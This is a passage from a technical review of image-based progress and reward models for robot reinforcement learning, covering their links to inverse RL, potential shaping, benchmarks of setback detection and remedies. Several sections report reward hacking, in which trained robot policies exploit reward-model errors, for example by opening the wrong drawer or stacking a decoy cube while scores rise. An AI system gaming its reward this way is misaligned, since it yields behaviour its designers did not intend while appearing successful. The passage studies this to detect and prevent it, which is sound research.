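Researchers disagree about whether image-based rewards count as IRL. Liu and colleagues, who developed TimeRewarder, classify VIP, Rank2Reward and similar methods as IRL. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) also classifies a reward based on the distance between the current frame and a goal frame as IRL. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish IRL from progress models. They describe IRL as inferring rewards that explain what the demonstrator did, while a progress model directly scores how far a task has advanced, so it can also score a robot that does the task differently. The two approaches still share some mathematics, because a progress score behaves much like the value function of an assumed reward.

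### Assumptions in place of a behavioural model

IRL infers a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be a good choice, so it needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, such as perfect or noisy optimality. Image-based methods replace this model with an assumption about the recording. Similarity methods usually assume that the last frame shows the goal or that a sentence describes it. Ordering methods assume that later frames show more progress.

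| Family | Evidence | Main assumption | Output | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, optimal demonstrator | States, actions and their effects | The demonstrator always picks a best action | Reward | How much worse the other actions are |
| IRL, noisy demonstrator | States, actions and their effects | The demonstrator picks better actions more often | Reward, or a distribution over rewards | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
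| Adversarial IRL | States, actions and the learner's own attempts | The demonstrator picks better actions more often | Reward and policy | Potential shaping, unless the reward depends only on the state |
| Similarity to a goal | A goal image or a sentence | The image or sentence shows everything that matters | Score for each image | Which visible details matter |
| Similarity to a demonstration | One or more videos | The whole video is worth repeating | Score for each frame or attempt | Which parts were incidental |
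| Frame ordering | Successful videos | Later frames are better | Ranking or progress score | The spacing of the scores, and the scores of unfamiliar scenes |

In the corridor, the frame-order reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) is in the feasible set, but so are (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). A demonstrator whose reward is (0, 0, −1, 1) dislikes position 3 but produces the same video, so the frame-order method still gives that position the second-highest score. Classical IRL methods also have to choose from this set, but they use an explicit rule, such as a penalty on large rewards or a prior.

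Skalse and Abate write mainly for people who want to infer a demonstrator's true preferences. Image-based rewards are of little use for that, because they assume the goal instead of inferring it. The assumption is often reasonable for teaching a skill, since whoever collected the videos chose ones that end in success.

### Progress scores as value functions

A progress score is more like a value function than a reward function. A progress model gives position 3 a high score because it is one step from the goal, even if position 3 has no reward of its own.

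In the corridor, the match is exact. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches position 4. Without discounting, the values of the four positions are −3, −2, −1 and 0. Dividing them by 3 and adding 1 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), the same numbers that frame order gives.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, build on this connection. They train a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict how many steps remain before the robot reaches a goal. If d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from image o to goal g, then

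V^μ(o, g) = −d(o, g)

is the undiscounted value function of the demonstrators' own policy μ, for a reward of −1 per step until the goal. The reward is an assumption here, and the model learns the values by counting steps in recordings.

One of their examples shows how such a value can differ from how close the task looks to being finished. A robot had picked up a peg at an angle that made it impossible to insert, and the predicted number of remaining steps stayed high. When the robot dropped the peg, the prediction fell because the robot could now pick it up correctly. A score based on similarity to the finished task might well have penalised the drop.

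VIP's distances estimate the discounted version of the same quantity. Ma and colleagues start from the problem of finding a policy for a person that reaches the goal quickly while behaving much like the people in the videos:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ, g)] − KL(d^π ‖ d^D)

The reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The distribution d^π describes which images and actions the policy visits, d^D describes those in the videos, and KL measures how far apart they are. Nobody can solve this problem directly, because ordinary videos do not record actions. But it has a dual, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value, in which the unknown is a value function. The dual does not involve actions as long as each action has only one possible outcome. VIP's loss comes from this dual, with the negative embedding distance in place of the value function.

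Subtracting the ideal VIP distances for the corridor (2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0) from 10 gives 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, the optimal values for the true reward (0, 0, 0, 1). VIP would thus have the right values without inferring the true reward, because the reward it assumes differs from it only by a constant.

Treating a progress score as a value function also changes which reward it implies. Rearranging the Bellman equation for a robot that moves right gives

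R(s) = p(s) − γp(s')

where p is the progress score. With p = (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), the implied reward is about (−0.3, −0.27, −0.23, 0.1). This reward is feasible too, but it makes every position before the goal costly. If the scores serve directly as rewards, position 3 instead pays 2/3 at every step.

Progress and value can also differ. Liang and colleagues' survey treats them as separate kinds of output because value is the expected return, which depends on what the robot will do next. If a robot drops a cup but can easily pick it up again, less of the task is complete, but the expected return may hardly change.

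### Paying for progress or for changes in progress

Suppose an episode in the corridor now ends as soon as the robot reaches position 4, as it would if someone stopped the robot after each success. The table shows the return from position 3 under three ways of turning progress into a reward.

| Reward for each step | Stay at position 3 forever | Move to position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress score of the position reached | 6.67 | 1 |
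| The same score minus 1 | −3.33 | 0 |
| Change in progress score | 0 | 0.33 |

With the first reward, the robot gets the most reward by never finishing the task. It gets 2/3 at every step if it waits, but only a single reward of 1 if it finishes. Rewarding the change in progress fixes this, because the robot gets nothing for waiting.

Subtracting 1 from every score also removes it. Earlier, adding a constant to the reward made no difference, because the robot kept collecting rewards at position 4 forever. Once episodes can end, adding a constant favours either long or short episodes, depending on its sign.

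VIP pays for the change in similarity, where similarity S is the negative distance to the goal image. Ma and colleagues justify this with an identity:

S(o') − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o') + [γS(o') − S(o)]

Here o is the current image and o' is the next one. The first term on the right is a reward for similarity to the goal, multiplied by 1 − γ. The term in brackets is potential shaping with S as the potential. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewarding changes in similarity keeps the same optimal policy as rewarding similarity itself, while making learning more efficient and robust.

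The first and third rows of the table seem to contradict this, since they lead to opposite behaviour. The explanation lies in how the episode ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the return after potential shaping for a path of T steps:

G' = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever. With scores from 0 to 1, it equals 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the episode ends at position 4 after one step, so shaping gives the robot an extra incentive to finish. VIP's similarity is 0 when the image matches the goal exactly, so the term is zero when an episode ends successfully, and the identity works as Ma and colleagues say. The second row of the table uses scores of this kind and ranks the two choices in the same order as the third.

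*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that shaping can change the optimal policy whenever an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential. The usual remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in every final state. VIP's guarantee doesn't strictly hold in Ma and colleagues' kitchen simulations, which had limits of 50 or 100 steps and could stop the robot far from the goal. The leftover potential term favours stopping close to the goal, so it probably did little harm there.

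Ghasemipour and colleagues also reward changes, in their case reductions in the predicted number of remaining steps. They apply the same identity with V^μ in place of S. The term (1 − γ)V^μ(o') then favours states from which the demonstrators could finish quickly. A robot can therefore become faster than the demonstrators while staying in situations they handled well. In a simple simulation, the demonstrations took a point through five unnecessary waypoints before the goal. Behavioural cloning copied the detours, while practice with the learned reward soon brought the point close to the best route.

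On a table-top robot, adding practice equal to 10% of the original robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations for cloning raised it only to 60%. Ghasemipour and colleagues ended each episode once the model predicted that almost no steps remained, because otherwise much of the data would have shown the robot idle after it had finished.

### When paying for changes still rewards waiting

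Discounting can bring back some of the incentive to wait. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, add up the discounted changes in a progress score Φ over an episode that never ends and get

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), summed from t = 1

The starting score is fixed, so the robot maximises the time it spends at high progress, and may avoid a risky step that could complete the task. If the episode ends at the goal, the full formula adds a term that makes finishing worth as much as staying at the goal forever. This is why the robot in the last row of the table finishes, but with this term a robot may still avoid the risky step.

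Suppose each attempt to enter position 4 succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise sends the robot back to position 1. If the robot stays at position 3, its changes in progress add up to 0. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, the expected discounted sum of those changes is about −0.03, because each failure immediately reduces progress by 2/3, while the robot regains that progress over later, discounted steps. Waiting therefore gives the higher total, although the robot would almost certainly succeed in the end if it kept trying. Without discounting, the total for trying until it succeeds would be 1/3.

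Tan and colleagues solve this by giving a reward of 1 for completing the task and, like Nie and colleagues, adding progress as potential shaping. Under the completion reward alone, waiting earns nothing, so the robot keeps trying, and the shaping guides it along the way. When they removed this form of shaping, the average success rate on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, as robots reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there.

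This makes the completion signal crucial. Tan and colleagues' system declares a task complete when the model's own progress score reaches 0.95. If the model scores an unfinished task that high, the robot still receives the completion reward, and the theorem about potential shaping does not rule out this error.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained software agents that inspect a series of images, and compared rewarding them for their progress score with rewarding them for changes in that score. The score is the share of subgoals that a checking program has verified. An agent rewarded for its score at every step is rewarded repeatedly for the same subgoal. Rewarding changes gives credit for each subgoal once, and losing and regaining a subgoal adds no net progress. With the same training budget, rewarding changes raised the completion rate by 3.2 percentage points, a much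 smaller difference than in Tan and colleagues' robot experiments. The two results are hard to compare, because Chen and colleagues' alternative rewarded progress itself and Tan and colleagues also used a completion reward.

### What frame order leaves open

Even a perfect ordering of frames doesn't determine how much better one frame is than another. Suppose the robot is at position 2 with one move left. It can move to position 3 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of ending at position 4 or position 1. Only the final score counts, as it does when the robot's reward is the undiscounted change in progress. The table compares the frame-order scores with their squares, which put the positions in the same order.

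| Scores for positions 1 to 4 | Certain move to 3 | Gamble between 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1/9, 4/9, 1) | 0.44 | 0.5 |

Both sets of scores have a perfect VOC of 1, but they lead to different actions. A demonstrator who cares only about reaching position 4 would take the gamble, since position 3 is worth nothing if there is no time left to finish, but one who values partial progress might not.

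This ambiguity is worse than in IRL with a noisy demonstrator, where the rewards that fit the demonstrations at least all rank policies the same way in the original environment, including risky policies. Liang and colleagues similarly point out that scores learned from preferences are meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons.

Developers fill this gap in various ways:

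- TimeRewarder uses elapsed time, so equal intervals count as equal progress.
- Tan and colleagues have people mark the boundaries between subtasks, and give each subtask an equal share of the total.
- Wang and colleagues give each stage a fixed share for the task, and lower the target during errors that annotators have marked.
- Chen and colleagues give every subgoal the same weight unless someone specifies otherwise.

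These choices can affect what a robot does. If walking to position 3 is one subtask and entering position 4 is another, giving them equal shares produces scores of (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1), which make the certain move and the gamble equally good. If the scores are based on elapsed time, they also depend on when the recording ends. Suppose the camera keeps running for three more frames after the demonstrator reaches position 4. A model that receives one frame at a time learns the average label for each position, which is 1/3 for position 3 and 3/4 for position 4. The gamble is then worth 0.375 and beats the certain move. Liang and colleagues note that the training targets for RynnValue, a model that predicts the seconds left until completion, similarly depend on speed, pauses and where the recording ends.

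Maksyuta and colleagues regard absolute progress scales as ambiguous and use only the rank correlation as a reward. This avoids having to choose how to space the scale, but a series of small advances in the correct order receives the same reward as a series of large ones.

### What the methods give up

Adversarial IRL corrects mistakes in the reward by comparing the demonstrations with the learner's own attempts, but a progress model that stays fixed during practice isn't corrected this way. Some methods partly restore this correction. Rank2Reward adds a discriminator, and *ProgAgent* (2026) trains its progress model on the learner's attempts as well as on expert videos. ProgAgent's "push-back" loss moves predictions for unfamiliar behaviour towards zero progress and high uncertainty.

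Tan and colleagues use a check that needs no further training. Their model estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image. The two estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, so the system gives new scores less weight when the estimates differ. The check can't catch an error that affects both estimates in the same way.

Leaving out actions also discards evidence about what the demonstrator wants. IRL can infer that a noisy demonstrator dislikes position 3 from how rarely it stays there. In a progress model, a shorter pause there only slightly changes the time labels, so position 3 still scores higher than position 2.

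Without a model of the environment's dynamics, a progress model also cannot separate what the demonstrator wants from how the environment works. A progress score corresponds more closely to AIRL's shaping function h than to g, the part meant to carry over to a new environment. If someone blocks the way from position 3 to position 4 and installs a lift from position 1 to the goal, position 1 becomes the best place to start, but it still has the lowest progress score. A robot that chooses the neighbouring position with the highest score would get stuck at position 3.

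### What they gain

In return, training is much simpler. A progress model learns from labelled frames or pairs of frames, as an ordinary image classifier does, so there is no need to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. The robot still has to learn a policy, but the reward can be fixed before it starts.

IRL can also avoid solving the inner problem repeatedly if it has the demonstrator's actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first trains a classifier to predict those actions, then uses regression to estimate the Q-function. The reward is still ambiguous, so the analyst has to add a constraint, such as a known reward for one "anchor" action in each state.

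The corridor shows how such a constraint works. For a noisy demonstrator under maximum causal entropy, the log probability of staying in a position is R − (1 − γ)V. Suppose the analyst knows that staying at position 3 has a reward of 0 and sees the demonstrator do so 14.8% of the time. The value is then −log(0.148)/0.1, or about 19.1, which matches the soft value calculated earlier. The analyst can find the values of the other positions the same way, and then the remaining rewards. A progress model also relies on an extra assumption, but it assumes a reward for the whole task and estimates values from the timing of the frames.

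Learning from ordinary video is therefore a more distinctive advantage of image-based rewards than simpler training. The classical methods cannot learn from clips like those used to train VIP unless someone first recovers the actions or, as GAIfO does, replaces them with changes between states.

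## Whether visual rewards track the task, and what optimising them does

A reward model that does well on successful videos may be tracking progress on the task or only elapsed time. The difference matters most when a robot trains on the model's scores, because training favours any behaviour that scores higher than it should.

### A benchmark of real failures

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K to separate progress from elapsed time. It contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks with learned policies. The failures arose naturally during these attempts. Four groups of videos test particular weaknesses:

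- **Motion without effect:** the robot wipes the table but the stain remains.
- **Wrong object or place:** the robot carries out the right action on the wrong thing, or puts the right thing in the wrong place.
- **Lost achievement:** the robot completes part of the task and later undoes it.
- **Hidden view:** the camera does not show the part of the scene that decides the outcome.

To label a video, the researchers first listed what its instruction requires and whether each requirement has to stay true. An object on a shelf must stay there, for example, while a required action still counts after the robot moves on. Annotators then marked each completion, failed attempt and loss, frame by frame. A program turned these marks into a score that can fall as well as rise. Separate labels record whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task. The view is sufficient in 715 videos, partly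 sufficient in 374 and insufficient in 28.

The test for setbacks uses one frame per second and looks at neighbouring frames between which the labelled score changes. There are 17,381 such changes, of which 1,702 are falls. A model detects a fall if its own score also drops. Recall is the share of falls that the model detects, precision is the share of its reported falls that are real, and the F1 score combines them:

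F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the corridor robot slips back once on its way to the goal, so that the video shows positions 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The labelled score rises four times and falls once. A score based on elapsed time rises all five times, so its recall and F1 for falls are both 0, but its accuracy is still 80%. Across the whole benchmark, always answering "rising" would be right about 90% of the time, so accuracy is not very informative here.

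Liang and colleagues tested 27 models: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. They also calculated VOC on the successful runs, using an ordinary correlation with elapsed time instead of a rank correlation. The table shows some results for models given a single camera view.

| Source of the score | VOC | F1 for setbacks |
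|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.683 | 0.225 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, scoring whole videos | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring whole videos | 0.898 | 0.366 |

The clock has a perfect VOC and detects no setbacks. RoboReward comes close to this pattern, detecting only 4.4% of the falls, and about a fifth of the falls it reported were real. RoboReward grades finished attempts, so Liang and colleagues had to apply it to longer and longer portions of each video. Its grade stayed the same at 73% of the labelled changes.

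Many other specialised models have the opposite problem. The median one reported a setback 25% of the time when the robot was making progress. The general-purpose models rarely reported setbacks when they scored whole videos, and missed more than three quarters of the setbacks that occurred.

### Which setbacks the models miss

In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the whole shelf over after almost 20 seconds, and the labelled score drops to zero. Liang and colleagues compared nine models on this video. The scores from five models dropped to 0.05 or below, but the scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

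Dropped objects are easier to detect than misplaced ones. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. When the general-purpose models scored whole videos, they detected 12 to 39% of the falls in task progress that followed a drop or failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a wrong placement. Specialised models detected wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half.

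Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved. VLAC-Cut, a model trained on recordings that include failures and recoveries, detected only 15% of them, although it had the best overall F1 of the specialised single-camera models. These percentages could change considerably with more data, because they are based on only 66 such falls from seven runs.

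The overall F1 also depends on the labelling rules. The rules give temporary credit during an attempt and withdraw it if the attempt fails, and about half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt. A model that never gave credit for the attempt would count as missing the fall, even though its score might be reasonable.

Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 models worse at telling progress from setbacks. In 22 videos the camera showed nothing of the task. When asked to compare neighbouring frames in these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress for 55 to 99% of the changes. No model's interface let it report that the evidence was missing, and the instructions for this comparison also required an answer of +1 or −1. The result therefore shows a gap in how people query these models, and possibly a weakness in the models themselves. When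 the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible when the task is out of view.

More cameras can help. On clips recorded by three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's average F1 for rises and falls increased from 0.635 with the main view alone to 0.727 with all three.

### Choosing among runs and training on a score

The models did much better at judging finished runs. Liang and colleagues took the 28 tasks in which some runs got further than others and checked whether the run with the highest final score was the most complete. The top-scoring run was the most complete in 85% of the tasks when GPT-6.1 Sol did the scoring, and in 75% with Flora-Rewarder, the best specialised model on this test. Picking a run at random would succeed 44% of the time, and one specialised model, TOPReward, did worse than that, at 38%.

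Final scores also work well for filtering data. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of runs with the highest Robometer scores, all of them were complete successes. The success rate was 93% when they selected runs by RoboReward score and 47% when they selected at random. RoboReward can therefore be a good filter even though it hardly ever detects a setback.

Selection demands less of a reward model than training does, because selection only requires ranking existing runs correctly, while training also changes which runs occur. Suppose the model wrongly scores 1% of a robot's attempts above any real success. An engineer who picks the highest-scoring of ten attempts has about a 10% chance of picking one of these, and with 100 attempts the chance rises to 63%. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common in the next round of attempts, so the 1% can grow into a large share of everything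 the robot does. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harder a system optimises a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be. By their standard, no current model is ready to supply rewards at every step of training.

Their benchmark measures scores on fixed recordings, so it cannot show how much these errors harm training. Measuring that requires training a policy against the reward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

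Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, ran this kind of experiment on a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not open the middle one far enough. The simulator measured these outcomes from the drawers' positions, independently of the reward model.

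The robot started with a diffusion policy, which produces short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts; another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run. In the main experiment, the only reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the end of each attempt. The table gives the changes in percentage points on 512 test attempts, averaged over three to five training runs.

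| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The uncertainty is about 3 to 5 points either way, so the last row is consistent with no change in wrong-object failures. All three learned rewards made the robot more successful but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer, which an engineer tracking only the success rate would have missed.

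Robometer's published recipe rewards progress and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this success signal triggered in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Other methods that rely on a model's own completion signal can make the same kind of error.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real arm, without further training, for 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure, but there were too few attempts to be certain of these gains.

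### Why an accurate model can still cause this

A common test of a reward model is how often it scores a random success above a random failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer passed with 85.0%. But 83% of the failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and Robometer scored successes above these 91.4% of the time. It scored successes above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

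0.83 × 91.4% + 0.17 × 53.9% ≈ 85%

To find out why, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer's scores evidently depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it named.

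The formula that RARO uses for language models also predicts which outcomes will become more common here. If a penalty of strength β holds the policy close to its starting version, the best new policy produces a run τ with probability

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

where p₀ is the run's probability under the initial policy and r is its reward. When training is gentle, meaning that β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace.

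On the drawer task, any kind of run can replace any other. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all runs together 0.32. Other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every run had the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, the shares would change as follows:

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
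| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer, even though successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues repeated this calculation more carefully, using the individual scores and choosing β to match the reward gained in training. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight training runs. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because the formula can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training can also create new behaviour.

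As optimisation gets stronger, the policy increasingly produces the runs with the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues showed this with a restricted policy that could choose only among 24 fixed sources of noise. In one drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an engineer would notice. Across two tasks and two reward models, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs with restricted policies.

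### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy, and these were the two outcomes to compare.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. When a decoy of nearly the same red as the target was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, which rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. They predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%. Their prediction also held for a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys.

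The swapped arrangement also shows that the rule depends on choosing the right comparison. Decoy stacks there averaged 0.52, against 0.34 for all attempts, so the comparison used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted an increase. The relevant comparison was with target stacks, which scored higher, at 0.73. Applying the rule to a new task requires working out what the policy would do instead of the failure.

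The resulting check needs one batch of attempts by the initial policy. A person or a simulator labels the outcomes, the reward model scores them, and the engineer compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average for the runs they compete with. The batches ranged from 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check finds only failures that someone has thought to label.

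### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, gentler training only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, they restored the recorded scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the images again. A robot that had opened the upper drawer now appeared beside a drawer that had not moved. Robometer then scored the new images as usual.

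This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed almost the same at 0.61. Training with the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

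Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. A simpler rule, which removed the reward whenever the robot moved an unnamed object, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

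The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it can't be applied directly to rewards from real camera images. It could also cause problems in tasks where the robot must move an object that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box blocking a drawer. The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task on a real robot. The initial policies were also weak. A policy that already succeeds most of the time would have fewer low-scoring failures that could become wrong-object failures, so the check might give a different result.

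### Policies that visual rewards have improved

Success did rise when the drawer robot trained with Robometer, and other experiments show that robots can learn a good deal from visual rewards. In the most demanding test, by Schroeder and colleagues, robots started with random actions and learned only from the scores of the team's own model, SOLE-R1, without demonstrations or any signal of success. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 was the reward model and five with Gemini 3 Pro. Robots trained with Robometer, RoboReward or ReWiND had almost no success outside Meta-World.

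SOLE-R1 trained far more successful policies than Robometer in these experiments, although their F1 scores for setbacks were similarly low (0.225 and 0.214). How well a model detects setbacks in fixed recordings is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to how well a robot will learn from that model.

Schroeder and colleagues looked for reward hacking by comparing each model's highest progress score with the highest true reward the robot achieved. GPT-5 and Gemini often gave high scores when the robot had achieved little. Failures with SOLE-R1 more often had low scores, which suggests that its reward was too flat or noisy to learn from. This comparison detects hacking when true success stays low, but it could miss a case like the drawer, where success and wrong-object failures rose together. The real-robot results come from one training run per task. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies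 can still exploit errors in the reward.

Most other successful methods, including TimeRewarder, ReWiND and Event2Reward, give the robot some independent information about success. Nie and colleagues compared Event2Reward with two other models on four groups of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection, adding each model to the ordinary task reward as potential-based shaping. The table shows average success rates.

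| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward helped in every group. Robometer helped in two but did worse than the task reward alone in the other two, even after Nie and colleagues adapted it to these tasks. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a misleading score can still slow learning, and these robots had limited practice.

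The score doesn't have to be very accurate to help train a policy. In the controlled comparison on four tasks described earlier, a model trained on time labels alone satisfied 42% of the annotated relations in recordings of setbacks from which the robot never recovered. Adding event comparisons to the training raised this to only 54%, but the average success rate during policy training rose from 19.6% to 36.7%.

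The task reward probably helps protect against the drawer problem, since opening the wrong drawer would not earn it. But Nie and colleagues report only success rates, so their results cannot show whether any particular kind of failure became more common.

### Whether reward models need examples of bad behaviour

The models may make these errors because they have seen too few failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics groups should collect and publish the recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour that they usually discard. They compared three reward models (ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL with GPT-5) with the judgments of people who had watched robots attempt the same task.

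When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on the better of two attempts 72–77% of the time. On tool-use tasks, agreement fell to 52–62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores.

Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by summing each model's scores over all the frames, which can reward waiting near the goal, as in the corridor. If the recordings differed in length, some of the disagreement may come from the summing rather than the scores themselves.

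They then gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the videos were not enough, but adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10%. To get these scores, Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts as people had. They tested the examples with only one model, on table-top tasks, and did not train any robots with the improved scores.

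Tian and colleagues consider several objections. Vision-language models have already been trained on many accidents from the internet, but these seldom show which robot behaviour people would reject. Cameras cannot record force or touch, but the human judges managed without that information too. One proposed alternative to collecting failures is to measure the model's uncertainty, but they argue that successes alone make it very hard to estimate how often a model wrongly accepts failures. They are more open to rewards written as formal rules, which could complement learned ones but have been difficult to apply outside controlled settings.

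Other experiments support their case. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and the same videos reversed, reward hacking increased substantially. The event comparisons that helped Nie and colleagues' robots came from recordings of real setbacks. But the failures also have to be of the right kind. Robometer's training data included failed attempts and videos with mismatched instructions, yet it still could not identify which drawer the robot was supposed to open. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

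They also tried a more direct remedy on a second version of the drawer task, training a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Earlier versions of the policy had made many of these attempts. Training with Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. When they multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate of success, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier alone did just as well, so on this task Robometer added nothing measurable once labelled failures were available.
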